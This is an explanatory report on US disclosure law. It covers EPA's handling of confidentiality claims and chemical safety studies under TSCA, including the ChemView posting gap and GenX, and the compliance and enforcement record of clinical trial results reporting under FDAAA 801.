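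Industry objected that disclosing a chemical's name reveals the process used to make it. EPA answered in *Claims of Confidentiality of Certain Chemical Identities* (2010), using formaldehyde as an example. Any chemist could work out that oxidising methanol produces formaldehyde, but would know this from training rather than from the name. EPA argued that if the name were treated as disclosing whatever a competitor could infer through expertise, companies could keep almost every name secret.

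The new policy also let EPA deal with claims more quickly by sending a company a letter stating that a name was clearly not entitled to protection. According to EPA's *Basic Information on Effort to Review Claims of Confidential Business Information (CBI)*, the agency would then publish the information on the thirty-first day after the company received the decision, unless the company challenged it in federal court. EPA began to check new safety studies of chemicals on the market as they arrived. It also set a goal of reviewing more than 22,000 older cases by 2015, which would have taken more than 1,500 years at fourteen challenges a year.

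The first results came in March 2011, when EPA released the names of the chemicals in 42 safety studies, 41 of which were notices of substantial risk (Denison 2011, *EPA's right-to-know effort declassifies the chemicals in 42 health and safety studies*). Another release covered chemicals used in air fresheners and in non-stick and stain-resistant materials, according to the coatings trade magazine PCI. A later PCI article, *EPA Releases Formerly Confidential Chemical Information*, reports that since 2009, 577 chemical names had ceased to be confidential and more than 1,000 safety studies had become accessible.

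These totals do not show what share of the 22,000 cases EPA had dealt with, because one chemical can appear in several studies and some of the older cases may not have contained a study. Companies also gave up some claims voluntarily after EPA asked them to recheck their files, and some of the studies had already been available in limited circumstances. Even so, EPA opened far more studies in a few years than it had in the previous decade, under the same statute. The approach's weakness was its dependence on EPA's priorities. The agency had already abandoned substantiation for new chemicals once, and the challenge programme it started in 1990 had dwindled to a handful of cases a year.

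### The 2016 rules

The 2016 amendments to TSCA moved much of the burden of proof to companies. When a company claims that information is secret, it must now state that it has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and that no other federal law requires its disclosure. The company must also have a reasonable basis for believing that disclosure would probably cause substantial harm to its competitive position, and that competitors could not easily discover the information by taking the product apart. For many kinds of information, it must substantiate the claim at the same time, and an authorised official must certify that the statement and the supporting information are true.

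TSCA's requirement to show competitive harm has become more important since the *Argus Leader* ruling removed that requirement from Exemption 4. A chemical company seeking protection under TSCA still has to explain how disclosure would help its competitors. The company that worried about "unnecessary concern" in the Hampshire report would have trouble doing so.

The duty to substantiate confidentiality claims has large exceptions. It doesn't cover certain information about processes, sales, customers, suppliers, production volumes, specific uses and the composition of mixtures, or the names of new chemicals that are not yet on sale. The Environmental Defense Fund wanted EPA, once a chemical reached the market, to require substantiation for claims made before then and to review them routinely. The D.C. Circuit rejected this in its ruling on EPA's confidentiality rule, according to Justia's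 summary of *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA* (2024).

EPA has ninety days after receiving a claim to review it if it concerns the name of a chemical already on the market. Within the same period, EPA must review a representative sample of at least 25 percent of other claims that are not exempt. Most of these other claims can therefore go unreviewed, but a company can't be sure that its own will. If EPA rejects a claim for a name and the company does not appeal, the agency moves the name to the public part of the TSCA Inventory. If EPA approves the claim, it gives the chemical a unique identifier, so readers can still tell which documents concern the same substance.

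EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program* covers cases that the agency received between June 2016 and April 1, 2025. EPA had made final determinations in 10,693 of them:

| Result | Cases | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Approved all the claims it reviewed | 6,483 | 61% |
| Denied all the claims it reviewed | 3,042 | 28% |
| Approved some and denied others | 1,168 | 11% |

Companies had withdrawn all their claims in another 573 cases. The approval rate is weak evidence that claims have become much better since the years when companies gave up nearly everything that EPA challenged, because EPA chose those earlier claims for looking doubtful and now reviews claims whether or not they do. The new rules may also have discouraged some companies from making weak claims, and claims that were never made would not appear in the table. The figures also don't show how often companies tried to hide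 safety studies, because they combine claims on studies with claims on every other kind of information that needs review.

The table also appears to contain an error. It lists 17,364 cases as still under review, but EPA had finished 17,507 of the 25,027 cases, which leaves only 7,520. Someone may have put the 17,364 in the wrong row, since it is close to the number of finished cases. The October 2024 version of the table lists 7,121 cases under review, which also suggests that the true figure was between 7,000 and 8,000.

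Even the smaller backlog is a problem for a system with a ninety-day deadline. The total caseload grew by only 1,948 between October 2024 and April 2025, so more than 5,500 of the unfinished cases had probably been waiting for at least six months. Some of these may not have been late, because they may have belonged to a separate review of secret names in the TSCA Inventory, which EPA had until February 2026 to finish. But EPA made only 464 final determinations in those six months, so companies with weak claims could still benefit from delay.

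A review also helps the public only if EPA applies the statute correctly. After the reform, EDF complained that EPA had approved several claims that chemical names in notices of substantial risk were confidential, although the agency's own regulations treat the name as part of a safety study. Substantiation helps a reviewer see that a claim is weak, but it can't stop the reviewer from approving a claim that section 14(b) rules out.

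### The first expiry dates

Confidentiality claims under the 2016 rules last for ten years, unless they are exempt or the company obtains an extension. The first began to expire on June 22, 2026. EPA published its first list of expiring claims on April 24 (Anderson 2026, *EPA Publishes List of TSCA CBI Claims Approaching Expiration*). The list gives each claim's case number, submission type and expiry date, but not the company's name.

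Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Releases First List of Expiring TSCA CBI Claims*, a law firm's advice to chemical companies, explains the procedure. EPA must notify the company at least sixty days before a claim expires. The company then has to request an extension at least thirty days before expiry and substantiate its need for continued secrecy. For the first claims, that deadline was May 23. EPA has to decide by the expiry date and can extend protection for up to ten more years. Companies cannot use the request to broaden a claim or to revive one they withdrew or EPA denied.

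A company's claim to keep a chemical's name secret can expire in less than ten years, because EPA counts the ten years from the first claim for that name that it approved after the reform, even if a different company made it. If EPA had approved a competitor's claim for the solvent's name in 2017, a claim that Larkfield made in 2022 would expire after five years.

This system gives EPA a second chance to examine claims outside its 25 percent sample. A company has to defend such a claim after ten years, and the claim lapses if the company does nothing. Many claims may lapse by oversight, because staff leave, companies merge, and people lose their passwords to EPA's reporting system. The law firm warns its clients about all three problems. Chemical company representatives told GAO in 2005 that they would not mind renewing claims, as long as they had at least five years before they had to.

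It is still unclear how many of the first claims companies have let lapse, how many extensions EPA has granted, and whether any important safety information has come out as a result. Ten years is a long time to wait for a safety study that should never have been secret. The limit also does not apply to claims made before the 2016 amendments, including those that Hampshire examined. Nor is information published automatically when a claim expires. EPA (2026) told companies that if they miss the deadline, it no longer has to protect the information and may release it without further notice.

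## Permission to disclose and duty to publish

When a company's confidentiality claim fails or expires, EPA can publish the information but usually doesn't have to. Under EPA's 2023 confidentiality rule, the agency "may" publish information when a company submits it without claiming confidentiality, or makes a claim but fails to substantiate it. EDF challenged this discretion in its case against the rule, arguing that EPA had a duty to publish in both situations.

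The D.C. Circuit disagreed in December 2024. Judge Edwards wrote that TSCA "permits, but does not require" the disclosure of information that section 14(a) leaves unprotected. He reasoned that Congress had expressly required disclosure wherever it wanted it. Section 8(b)(7) requires EPA to disclose the identities of chemicals that have no valid confidentiality claim. Section 26(j) lists five categories, such as risk evaluation studies, that EPA "shall make available to the public", and section 14(d) lists circumstances in which EPA must disclose information. Section 5 also requires EPA to publish a list of the submissions it receives about new chemicals (EPA 2022). None of these provisions requires EPA to disclose a safety study simply because a company submitted it.

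Edwards wrote that EPA must release unprotected information when someone files a public records request, and EPA had told commenters that disclosure would not be "in doubt" in that case. Suppose Larkfield, the invented solvent maker, submits its rat study without a confidentiality claim. EPA could post the study the next day or leave it in a database for years, but it would have to hand the study over if a mechanics' union requested it.

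EPA said it wanted flexibility over when to publish, particularly when there was "little or no evident demand for the information". But people can't ask for a study they have never heard of. Until 2023, some of EPA's own regulations, including the one governing safety studies that companies submit under section 8(d), required the agency to automatically and immediately disclose any information that did not meet the statutory requirements for confidentiality. The court accepted EPA's explanation that it changed these rules because they varied too much and did not fully implement the 2016 amendments.

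### How studies reach EPA

Section 8(e) requires a company that makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical to "immediately inform" EPA if it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that the chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. The only exception is for a company that actually knows EPA already has adequate information about the risk. Companies should send these notices within 30 calendar days, according to EPA (2022). Whether a risk is substantial depends on how serious the effect is and how likely it is to occur.

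The company makes that judgement first, which is how Larkfield could withhold its finding of liver tumours. The notices that EPA does receive range from full laboratory reports to short memos with preliminary results. The memos are often about a substance that is not yet in commercial production, and EPA may not be able to use them in an assessment.

Under section 8(d), companies have to submit studies only after EPA issues a rule naming the chemicals. The rule can require lists or copies of unpublished studies, including studies still in progress. It can cover reassuring or ambiguous results, which companies don't have to report under section 8(e). EPA's *TSCA 8(d) Health and Safety Data Reporting Rule Updates* describes a 2021 rule for 50 chemicals. EPA had given 20 of them high priority for evaluation, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission was examining the other 30, which were flame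 retardants. In 2022 EPA added more than 1,700 study records to ChemView, its public database, many of them from this rule.

EPA has postponed the deadline for the next rule three times. In December 2024 it required manufacturers and importers of 16 chemicals, including benzene, bisphenol A, styrene and vinyl chloride, to submit their unpublished studies by March 2025. It first moved the deadline to June 2025 for vinyl chloride and September 2025 for the others, then to May 2026 for all of them. EPA's *Reporting Deadline Extension for the Health and Safety Data Reporting Rule* (2026) moved it again, to May 21, 2027. EPA explained that it was considering changes to the rule's scope and did not want companies to prepare submissions under requirements that might change.

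Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that fuel and petrochemical manufacturers are challenging the rule in the D.C. Circuit. The court paused the case in April 2025 for settlement talks, which led EPA to reconsider the rule. In mid-2026 the case was still on hold, and EPA had not proposed any changes to what companies must report.

Of the 47 comments on the latest postponement, 37 opposed it and seven supported it, but these counts mean little because 27 of the comments came from a mass letter campaign. Several commenters raised a serious objection, warning that companies might lose or discard unpublished studies during the delay under their ordinary record-keeping policies. EPA answered that its record-keeping requirements still applied.

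EPA also wrote that it generally did not expect the studies to alter its priorities or the outcomes of its evaluations. It is hard to see how EPA could know this about studies it hasn't read. The delay may hold up new research. EPA has given five of the 16 chemicals high priority for evaluation, and Beveridge & Diamond think EPA is unlikely to order tests on any of those five until it receives the existing studies. Because section 8(d) lets EPA choose the reporting date, companies' duty to submit depends on whether EPA is willing to enforce a deadline.

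### The gap in ChemView

EPA launched ChemView in 2013 and began posting notices of substantial risk there. It posted 481 notices in 2017 and 569 in 2018, then almost stopped. In late 2021, The Intercept's *EPA Withheld Reports of Substantial Risk Posed by 1,240 Chemicals* reported that EPA had received at least 1,240 notices since the beginning of 2019 but had posted only one. The unposted notices described cancer in people and animals, damage to the brain and nervous system, and chronic toxicity to honeybees. EPA had posted one more notice by December 2021, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Stops Posting ‘Critically Important’ Chemical Risk Data* (2021).

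EPA explained that posting the notices was "heavily manual" work and that the one employee who did it had retired in December 2018. It said colleagues who might have taken over were busy publishing companies' submissions about new chemicals, because a former head of EPA had promised Senator Carper of Delaware more openness about those. EPA also said that the programme was underfunded and that the law did not require it to keep ChemView up to date. The D.C. Circuit's later reading of TSCA supports EPA on the legal point.

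Critics suspected pressure from industry. Eve Gartner, a lawyer at the environmental group Earthjustice, told The Intercept that it made "perfect sense" that chemical manufacturers would have lobbied the Trump administration to stop releasing the notices. Manufacturers had objected when EPA began to reveal more chemical names in 2010. But The Intercept produced no record of such lobbying, and the gap continued through the first year of the Biden administration, which Gartner found harder to explain. According to Bloomberg Law, the gap also frustrated businesses that used the notices to make safety decisions.

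A staff shortage therefore seems the likelier cause, but EPA still chose where to put the staff it had. In 2019 it launched an online tool, which its staff call the "pizza tracker", that lets companies follow their products through the approval process. The Intercept reported that some of the staff who had posted notices moved to this project, which is hard to reconcile with EPA's account of a single employee who retired. EPA acknowledged that it had given the tracker priority and that resources for posting notices had dwindled to nothing, but denied that it had specifically shifted money from the notices to the tracker. It was easy for EPA to stop posting the notices because no law required it to post them.

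In January 2022 Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), a group that represents government whistleblowers, sued EPA under FOIA for the missing notices and for records showing who had stopped the posting and why. EPA started posting again on January 25, and the next day PEER credited the lawsuit in *EPA Belatedly Posts Industry Chemical Safety Warnings* (2022). The timing suggests that the lawsuit at least hurried EPA along. But the agency had already faced months of press coverage and had told The Intercept that it would try to fix the problem. EPA did not mention the lawsuit in its announcement, and described the new postings as the first phase of a move to automatic publication.

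EPA also pointed out that the notices had remained public, because anyone could ask its Docket Center for copies or read them there. That access doesn't replace a searchable database, where readers can find notices they didn't know existed. In 2019 The Intercept used ChemView to find notices about 40 new PFAS, a large family of long-lasting fluorinated chemicals. The studies in these notices reported kidney and testicular cancer, convulsions and abnormal skulls in animals.

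By November 2022 EPA had posted more than 3,300 notices from the gap, far more than The Intercept had counted or the roughly 1,300 PEER had estimated. EPA did not explain the difference, which may be partly due to different ways of counting follow-up submissions. The agency said it would try to post complete notices within a week of receiving them, and by October 2025 its system was uploading non-confidential ones automatically.

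### GenX

GenX is the trade name of a technology DuPont developed to make fluorinated plastics. People also use the name for the two main chemicals involved. DuPont introduced GenX to replace PFOA, an older PFAS that researchers had linked to cancer and thyroid disease. Between 2006 and 2013, the company sent EPA 16 notices of substantial risk about GenX. In laboratory animals, GenX caused many of the same problems as PFOA, including cancer and reproductive harm.

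These notices were in ChemView when The Intercept wrote about them in 2016, but EPA had not publicly announced them. The Intercept probably went too far in concluding that the agency seemed unaware of the studies. According to EPA's web page *GenX Chemicals Studies*, DuPont filed new-chemical notices for the two substances in 2008 and signed a consent order with the agency in 2009. The order limited workers' exposure and releases to the environment, and it required DuPont to test the chemicals for cancer and reproductive harm. At least one part of EPA therefore knew about GenX and had asked for some of the evidence. But according to the January 2021 version of the same page, the agency was still analysing the results.

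EPA published its final toxicity assessment on October 25, 2021. The Intercept reported that the assessment relied largely on information from DuPont's notices. EPA's *Human Health Toxicity Values for Hexafluoropropylene Oxide (HFPO) Dimer Acid* (2021) includes evidence from mouse studies that DuPont completed in 2010 and that a group of pathologists from the National Toxicology Program, a federal research programme, re-examined in 2019. EPA estimated that a person could swallow 0.000003 milligrams per kilogram of body weight every day for life without expected harm, or about 0.2 micrograms a day for a 70-kilogram adult. According to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Declares GenX Most Toxic of ‘Forever Chemicals’ Quartet* (2021), EPA's estimate was significantly lower than its figures for the three other PFAS it had reviewed since 2016.

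Fifteen years passed between DuPont's first notice and the assessment. It would be unfair to blame EPA for all fifteen, because some of the most important studies did not exist in 2006, but the assessment still came eleven years after the 2010 mouse studies. During that time, GenX got into the drinking water of more than a million people in North Carolina, according to The Intercept. The assessment described the chemical's hazards but did not set a limit on GenX in water. EPA planned to use the description in a later health advisory for drinking water.

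GenX doesn't seem to have been a rare exception. Truthout's *Toxic Teflon Chemical C8 Found in Tap Water in Several States* quotes Vincent Cogliano, who then directed EPA's main programme for assessing the toxicity of chemicals, on the studies that industry sends in: "A lot of them do just get filed away." In 2021 two EPA scientists, speaking anonymously for fear of retaliation, told The Intercept that EPA stored the notices in an internal database that was hard to search, and that nobody evaluated them. One of the scientists thought that EPA had probably reached the wrong conclusion about some chemicals as a result.

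EPA rejected this account. It told The Intercept that staff promptly review every notice to decide how concerning it is and what to do next. In February 2022, it added that assessors routinely use the notices, for example to estimate the hazards of a new chemical from test results on a similar one. It admitted that the internal database could be cumbersome.

EPA (2025) announced in October that it had cleared a backlog of more than 3,000 notices that needed review and routing to other parts of the agency. Staff marked 920 of them as high interest. The announcement had a political purpose, since it praised the Trump administration for clearing a backlog that had grown "over the last four years". The agency may also have checked the notices quickly when they arrived. Even so, if almost a third of them were important enough to send around the agency, the earlier reviews had left much of the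 work undone.

EPA was posting new notices in ChemView for much of the time this backlog was growing, so members of the public could have read some of the warnings before the EPA staff who needed them. EPA now alerts about 65 contacts across the agency to incoming notices, and sends staff a weekly email when one may be relevant to their work.

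## Publishing clinical trial results by a deadline

US law on clinical trials leaves much less to an agency's discretion than TSCA does. Section 801 of the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 (FDAAA 801) requires a trial's sponsor to post its results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register run by the National Library of Medicine, usually within a year. The results become public without a FOIA request or an official's decision that they deserve publication. But a sponsor that misses the deadline faces consequences only if the government pursues it, which has rarely happened.

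Congress passed the law after several companies had kept unfavourable results from doctors. In 2004 GlaxoSmithKline paid $2.5 million to settle a lawsuit over trials in which its antidepressant Paxil increased suicidal thoughts in children. Critics then accused Merck and Pfizer of withholding evidence that Vioxx, Celebrex and related painkillers raised the risk of heart disease. *Beyond Trial Registration* (Sim and Detmer, 2005) cited both cases in calling for a complete public register of trials and the release of all results.

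The trial register ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and from 2005 leading medical journals refused to publish trials that were not in a public register. Registration lets people notice when a trial's results never appear, but it doesn't require anyone to publish them.

### Which trials and which results

FDAAA 801 covers "applicable clinical trials". These are, roughly, studies that assign people to a treatment, test a drug, biological product or device that the FDA regulates, and have some connection with the United States, such as a hospital there that enrols patients. The law excludes small feasibility studies of devices and Phase 1 trials, which are usually small and test a drug's safety and dose in people for the first time. If a company abandons a drug because it harmed volunteers in a Phase 1 trial, this law does not require the company to post the finding, even if a competitor is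 about to test a similar compound.

For ten years it was often unclear which trials the law covered. A rule that took effect in January 2017, 42 CFR Part 11, set out criteria for coverage that match the fields in a trial's register entry. The responsible party is normally the sponsor, meaning the company, university or agency that initiated the trial. The sponsor can pass the duty to report to the lead investigator only if that investigator controls the data and has the right to publish them. An organisation that only pays for the trial has no duty to report.

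The responsible party must register the trial within 21 days of enrolling the first participant. Results are due one year after the "primary completion date", the day the last participant is measured for the trial's main outcome. Results for outcomes that take longer to measure can come later.

The rule requires sponsors to post tables of results rather than a full report. The tables give the number of people who started and finished in each group, the participants' basic characteristics, and the result for every main and secondary outcome the sponsor specified in advance. Separate tables list deaths from any cause, all serious adverse events, and any other adverse events that affected more than 5 percent of a group. Sponsors must also post the trial's protocol and its plan for statistical analysis.

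An outside scientist therefore gets much less than the "underlying information" that TSCA's definition of a study includes. The tables might show that four patients on a drug had liver failure and none on the placebo did, but not what dose each of the four took, for how long, or whether the company's doctors had classified a fifth case as something else. European regulators publish much longer reports on medicines. But the American tables are easier to compare, because every sponsor fills in the same fields. A reader can compare the deaths in ten trials of a drug in an afternoon, and can spot an empty row for a registered outcome more easily than a paragraph missing from an article.

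Sponsors must also keep their entries accurate. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre point out in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (*The Lancet*, 2020) that a sponsor breaks the law even if its trial appears overdue only because its entry is out of date. Outsiders can therefore check compliance from the register alone.

### Results for unapproved products

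The 2007 Act required companies to publish trial results for products that the FDA had approved. It left the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, to decide by rule whether to extend this requirement to products that had never reached the market. Companies objected that such results could reveal trade secrets and show competitors which lines of research were working and which had failed.

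HHS extended the duty anyway, but designed the rule to limit the commercial harm. Summary tables don't show how to make a product, and neither did the clinical data in the 1983 case on artificial lenses. Companies may black out trade secrets and confidential commercial information in the protocol, unless the rule requires the same information elsewhere in the entry, so they can't hide the trial's main outcome, for example.

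The rule also lets a company postpone posting results if it may still seek approval for the product and files a certificate before the one-year deadline. The results are then due 30 days after approval, or after certain other events that end the FDA's review, and never more than two years after the company filed the certificate. If the last measurement of a trial's main outcome was on March 1, 2025, a company with a certificate could wait until March 1, 2028 at the latest, but would then have to post the results even if it had given up on the drug. According to DeVito and colleagues' figures, 666 trials had such a certificate in September 2019, about one in seven of those that would otherwise have been due.

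This seems a better compromise than TSCA's ten-year confidentiality claims. A company's lead over its rivals is worth most while it is developing the product, which is roughly the period the certificate protects. However, the register, ClinicalTrials.gov, does not reveal whether a sponsor is testing a product under certain kinds of FDA application, because companies regard this as commercially confidential. DeVito and colleagues therefore had to leave out trials for which that detail determined whether the law applied.

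The rule left a large gap in the older evidence because it exempted trials that ended before January 18, 2017 if the FDA had not yet approved the product when they ended, even if it did so later. Companies therefore never had to report the results of many of the trials they had used to win approval in the previous decade. Charles Seife, the science writer who had already sued the FDA for the records behind an accelerated drug approval, challenged the exemption with Peter Lurie, a former FDA official. In *Seife v. HHS*, a federal court in New York ruled in February 2020 that the exemption contradicted the statute and that the results of these trials had to be reported once the FDA approved the product.

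*Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* describes the ruling as extending the law to trials conducted between 2007 and 2017. That is too broad, because the law already required results from trials of approved products in those years. The study also notes that the main public compliance tracker did not yet reflect the ruling in October 2020, so the tracker's figures left out some of the trials doctors most want to see.

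### Four measurements of compliance

In *Compliance with mandatory reporting of clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2012), Prayle, Hurley and Smyth made the first systematic check of whether trials were reporting results as required. They searched the register in January 2011 for trials that had finished in 2009, had a US site and were past Phase 1. They then used the FDA's database of approved drugs to identify 738 trials that seemed to be required to report results. Only 163 (22 percent) had posted them.

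This figure includes any results that were in the register in January 2011, when some of the trials had been finished for two years. The share that met the one-year deadline may therefore have been lower, though people often cite the figure as the share that reported on time, and the paper's abstract describes it that way. Gaps in the data also bias the figure downward. The researchers couldn't see which sponsors had permission to delay, and they sometimes had to guess whether a trial used the approved form of a drug. When they limited the sample to 347 trials that gave brand names for all their drugs, the share rose to 28 percent.

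After Henry Waxman, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles, demanded an explanation, the FDA rejected the finding and denied that sponsors were flouting the rules (Hawkes, 2012, *FDA disagrees with BMJ study that found clinical trials were not being reported*). Some of the disagreement was probably unavoidable, because nobody outside the government could identify the covered trials with certainty until the 2017 rule.

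The next and much larger study, *Compliance with results reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* (2015), by Anderson and colleagues, examined 13,327 trials that had ended between January 2008 and August 2012 and were "highly likely" to be covered. Only 13.4 percent had reported results within twelve months of ending, and 38.3 percent had reported by September 27, 2013. The newest trials had been over for only thirteen months by then, so the second figure is not a five-year reporting rate.

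Anderson and colleagues also reviewed a sample of the trials by hand and found that the label "highly likely" had overstated how many had to report results. About 45 percent of the industry-funded trials in that sample did not have to, compared with 6 percent of those funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. Industry funded almost two thirds of all the trials, so a large share of those that appeared to break the law had not.

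DeVito and colleagues were able to use the clearer criteria in the 2017 rule. They downloaded the whole register in September 2019 and found 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had submitted results on time for 1,722 of them (40.9 percent) and at some point for 2,686 (63.8 percent). Sponsors took a median of 424 days to report, 59 days more than the law allows. The on-time share had stopped rising in July 2018.

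The most recent figure is from April 2026, when the FDA announced that 29.6 percent of the studies that were highly likely to be covered and were past their deadline had no results in the register (FDA, 2026). The law firm King & Spalding noted in *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* that the agency did not disclose what period it had examined or how many of the trials involved drugs and how many involved devices.

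| Source | Trials | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Prayle and colleagues | 738 that finished in 2009 | 22% had results by January 2011 |
| Anderson and colleagues | 13,327 that ended from January 2008 to August 2012 | 13.4% reported within 12 months; 38.3% by September 2013 |
| DeVito and colleagues | 4,209 due by September 2019 under the 2017 rule | 40.9% reported on time; 63.8% by September 2019 |
| FDA | Number not given; past their deadline in 2026 | 29.6% had no results |

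The rows of this table measure different things, so they don't establish a steady improvement. The FDA's figure doesn't measure punctuality, because a trial that reported six years late counts as having results. The earlier samples include many trials that were exempt, while DeVito and colleagues excluded doubtful cases. The samples also allowed different amounts of time for late reporting. A trial due in August 2019 had only a few weeks to report late before DeVito and colleagues counted it as missing. The law also changed in 2017, when it began to cover trials of unapproved products.

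Studies that use the same method across several years are more useful. According to *Evaluation of Oncology Trial Results Reporting Over a 10-Year Period*, the share of cancer trials that reported within two years, in the register or a journal, rose from 5.1 percent for trials up to 2007 to 39.1 percent in 2017. *Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials* compared trials for one kind of brain cancer before and after the 2017 rule. Reporting within twelve months rose only from 10.1 to 16.8 percent, which could have been chance, but reporting within five years rose from 73.6 to 95.3 percent. George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, co-authored a comparison that found improvements after the rule, particularly in NIH-funded studies.

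Reporting therefore probably did become more common, though late reporting may have improved more than punctual reporting. How much of this the law caused is less clear. Prayle and colleagues found that 22 percent of trials that were required to report had posted results, compared with 10 percent of those that weren't, and took this as a sign that the legislation was working. But the trials required to report tested approved drugs, and most of the others didn't. Pressure from journals and funders also grew over the same years.

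### Companies and universities

Every study that compared companies with universities found that companies reported more of their results, even though companies have the most obvious reason to hide a bad one. In Prayle and colleagues' sample, 40 percent of trials funded only by industry had reported results, compared with 9 percent of the rest. In Anderson and colleagues' study, 17 percent of industry trials reported results within a year, compared with 8.1 percent of NIH trials and 5.7 percent of trials funded by other government bodies or universities, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Few trial sponsors meet data reporting deadlines*. The true gap was probably wider, because so many of the industry trials were exempt.

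DeVito and colleagues found the same pattern under the 2017 rule. After they adjusted for other features of the trials, the odds of reporting on time were about three times as high for companies as for sponsors outside industry and the US government. US government agencies had the lowest rate, reporting 31.4 percent of their trials on time. Experience made an even larger difference than the type of sponsor, with odds almost twelve times higher for the sponsors with the most registered trials than for those with the fewest.

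In *FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity*, Tidmarsh attributes the difference to staffing. Large companies have departments that deal with regulators, while a university may leave this work to each investigator. The FDA and a partnership it works with have recommended that universities set up central offices for it.

University researchers can also publish their results in journals. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* looked at 1,091 trials that reached primary completion between 2014 and 2017. Only 46 percent had results in a register, but 69 percent had a journal article. The sample included trials that FDAAA 801 doesn't cover, so the 46 percent is not a compliance rate. The higher share with journal articles suggests that many researchers who neglect the register are not trying to keep their findings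 secret.

People disagree about why trials go unreported. Marty Makary, who headed the FDA in April 2026, said that "companies are suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results" far too often. Wicks and Clissold, lawyers who write about FDA regulation, disagree in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (2026). In their experience, sponsors mostly fail to report because staff leave, deadlines slip, nobody knows who is responsible, or the original sponsor no longer exists. Universities and government agencies have a poor reporting record even though they have less money at stake in a result, which supports this explanation.

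But disorganisation may not explain the companies' missing trials. DeVito and colleagues found that overdue trials were more likely to stay unreported if a company had sponsored them. Companies tended to report around the deadline or not at all. Some of the missing trials probably belong to firms that went bankrupt, and others may have results that the company didn't want to publish. The compliance studies can't distinguish between these cases, because they only check whether results are present, and nobody outside the sponsor knows what the missing results would show. A trial register with 90 percent of its results could still mislead doctors if the missing 10 percent were the least favourable.

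### How the FDA enforces the law

The first formal step is a preliminary notice of noncompliance, or pre-notice. According to FDA's *Pre-Notices for Potential Noncompliance*, the agency uses this letter to describe the apparent violation and ask the sponsor to correct it within 30 days. If the FDA then concludes that the sponsor has broken the law, it can issue a public notice of noncompliance, which gives the sponsor another 30 days. After that, the sponsor may be fined up to $10,000 a day, before adjustment for inflation. The FDA can also seek an injunction or a criminal prosecution, and NIH can withhold grants.

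| Step | Times used |
|---|---|
| Informal reminder | Messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers on March 30, 2026 |
| Pre-notice | 232 between 2013 and April 2026 |
| Notice of noncompliance | 8 between April 2021 and July 2026, and apparently 2 more in October 2026 |
| Fine | None by July 2026 |

The count of pre-notices comes from Wicks and Clissold, and the record of formal notices and fines comes from FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov - Notices of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions*. DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement could have brought in more than $4 billion in fines by September 2019. No government would collect that much from hospitals and small biotechnology firms, but the estimate shows how far practice differed from the text of the law.

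The FDA was also slow to move from a pre-notice to a formal notice. Its lists give dates for both letters in seven of the eight cases that reached a formal notice. The pre-notice allowed 30 days, but even in the three fastest cases the formal notice came about nine months later. Mezzion Pharma, a drug company, received its pre-notice in December 2023 and its formal notice more than two years later, in January 2026.

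When the FDA did send a formal notice, sponsors seem to have responded. Acceleron Pharma, a US biotechnology company, received a pre-notice in July 2020 about a trial with negative results and did not reply. In April 2021 it became the first recipient of a formal notice, and it filed the results within a day, according to *Another drug firm faces potential fines*, a report from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS). Because it filed so quickly, the work of preparing tables was not the cause of the delay. The FDA lists a response letter for six of the eight formal notices. The campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM) has called the notices "highly successful" in producing compliance. Eight cases are too few to show how larger or more stubborn sponsors would react, but they don't support the idea that letters are useless without fines.

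The FDA could therefore have achieved a lot by sending more letters. For years outsiders couldn't easily see how few it sent. RAPS's *FDA could do more to enforce ClinicalTrials.gov* reports that Reshma Ramachandran of Yale School of Medicine and colleagues had to use FOIA to obtain the pre-notices, and received 58 for the period from 2013 to April 2021. DeVito and colleagues had counted 1,523 unreported trials in September 2019.

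In February 2023 UAEM petitioned the FDA to send at least 250 pre-notices a year, follow up more strictly and impose fines. A year later the FDA (2024) agreed to publish its pre-notices on a public dashboard but refused to step up enforcement, according to *Worst Pills, Best Pills News*. It also refused to impose fines, citing its discretion over such decisions (Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*). The agency had told DeVito and colleagues in 2018 that it preferred voluntary compliance and concentrated on high-risk trials, repeat offenders and sponsors that had broken other rules. That is a defensible way to use a small staff. But the FDA's total rose from 149 pre-notices in March 2024 to 232 in April 2026, or about 40 a year, so a sponsor with an overdue trial could reasonably expect never to receive one.

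On March 30, 2026, the FDA sent messages to far more sponsors than all the earlier letters combined had reached. The messages concerned more than 3,000 registered trials, some publicly funded, that lacked results or had not passed the National Library of Medicine's quality checks. The FDA asked for voluntary compliance and described the messages as an extra step before it considered regulatory action. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in its advice to clients, *FDA Sends Notices to More Than 2,200 Sponsors*, treated them as a possible sign of tougher enforcement.

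Tougher enforcement had been slow to appear by late November. Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data reporting*, reports that Duchesnay and Addex Pharma received the latest letters in October. The FDA had written to Duchesnay before about missing results from a trial in pregnant adolescents of Diclegis, its drug for nausea and vomiting in pregnancy. If both October letters were formal notices, the FDA has issued about ten in five and a half years. It is not yet clear how many of the 2,200 sponsors posted their results after the reminder, which would be worth knowing because a mass email costs far less than investigating each trial.

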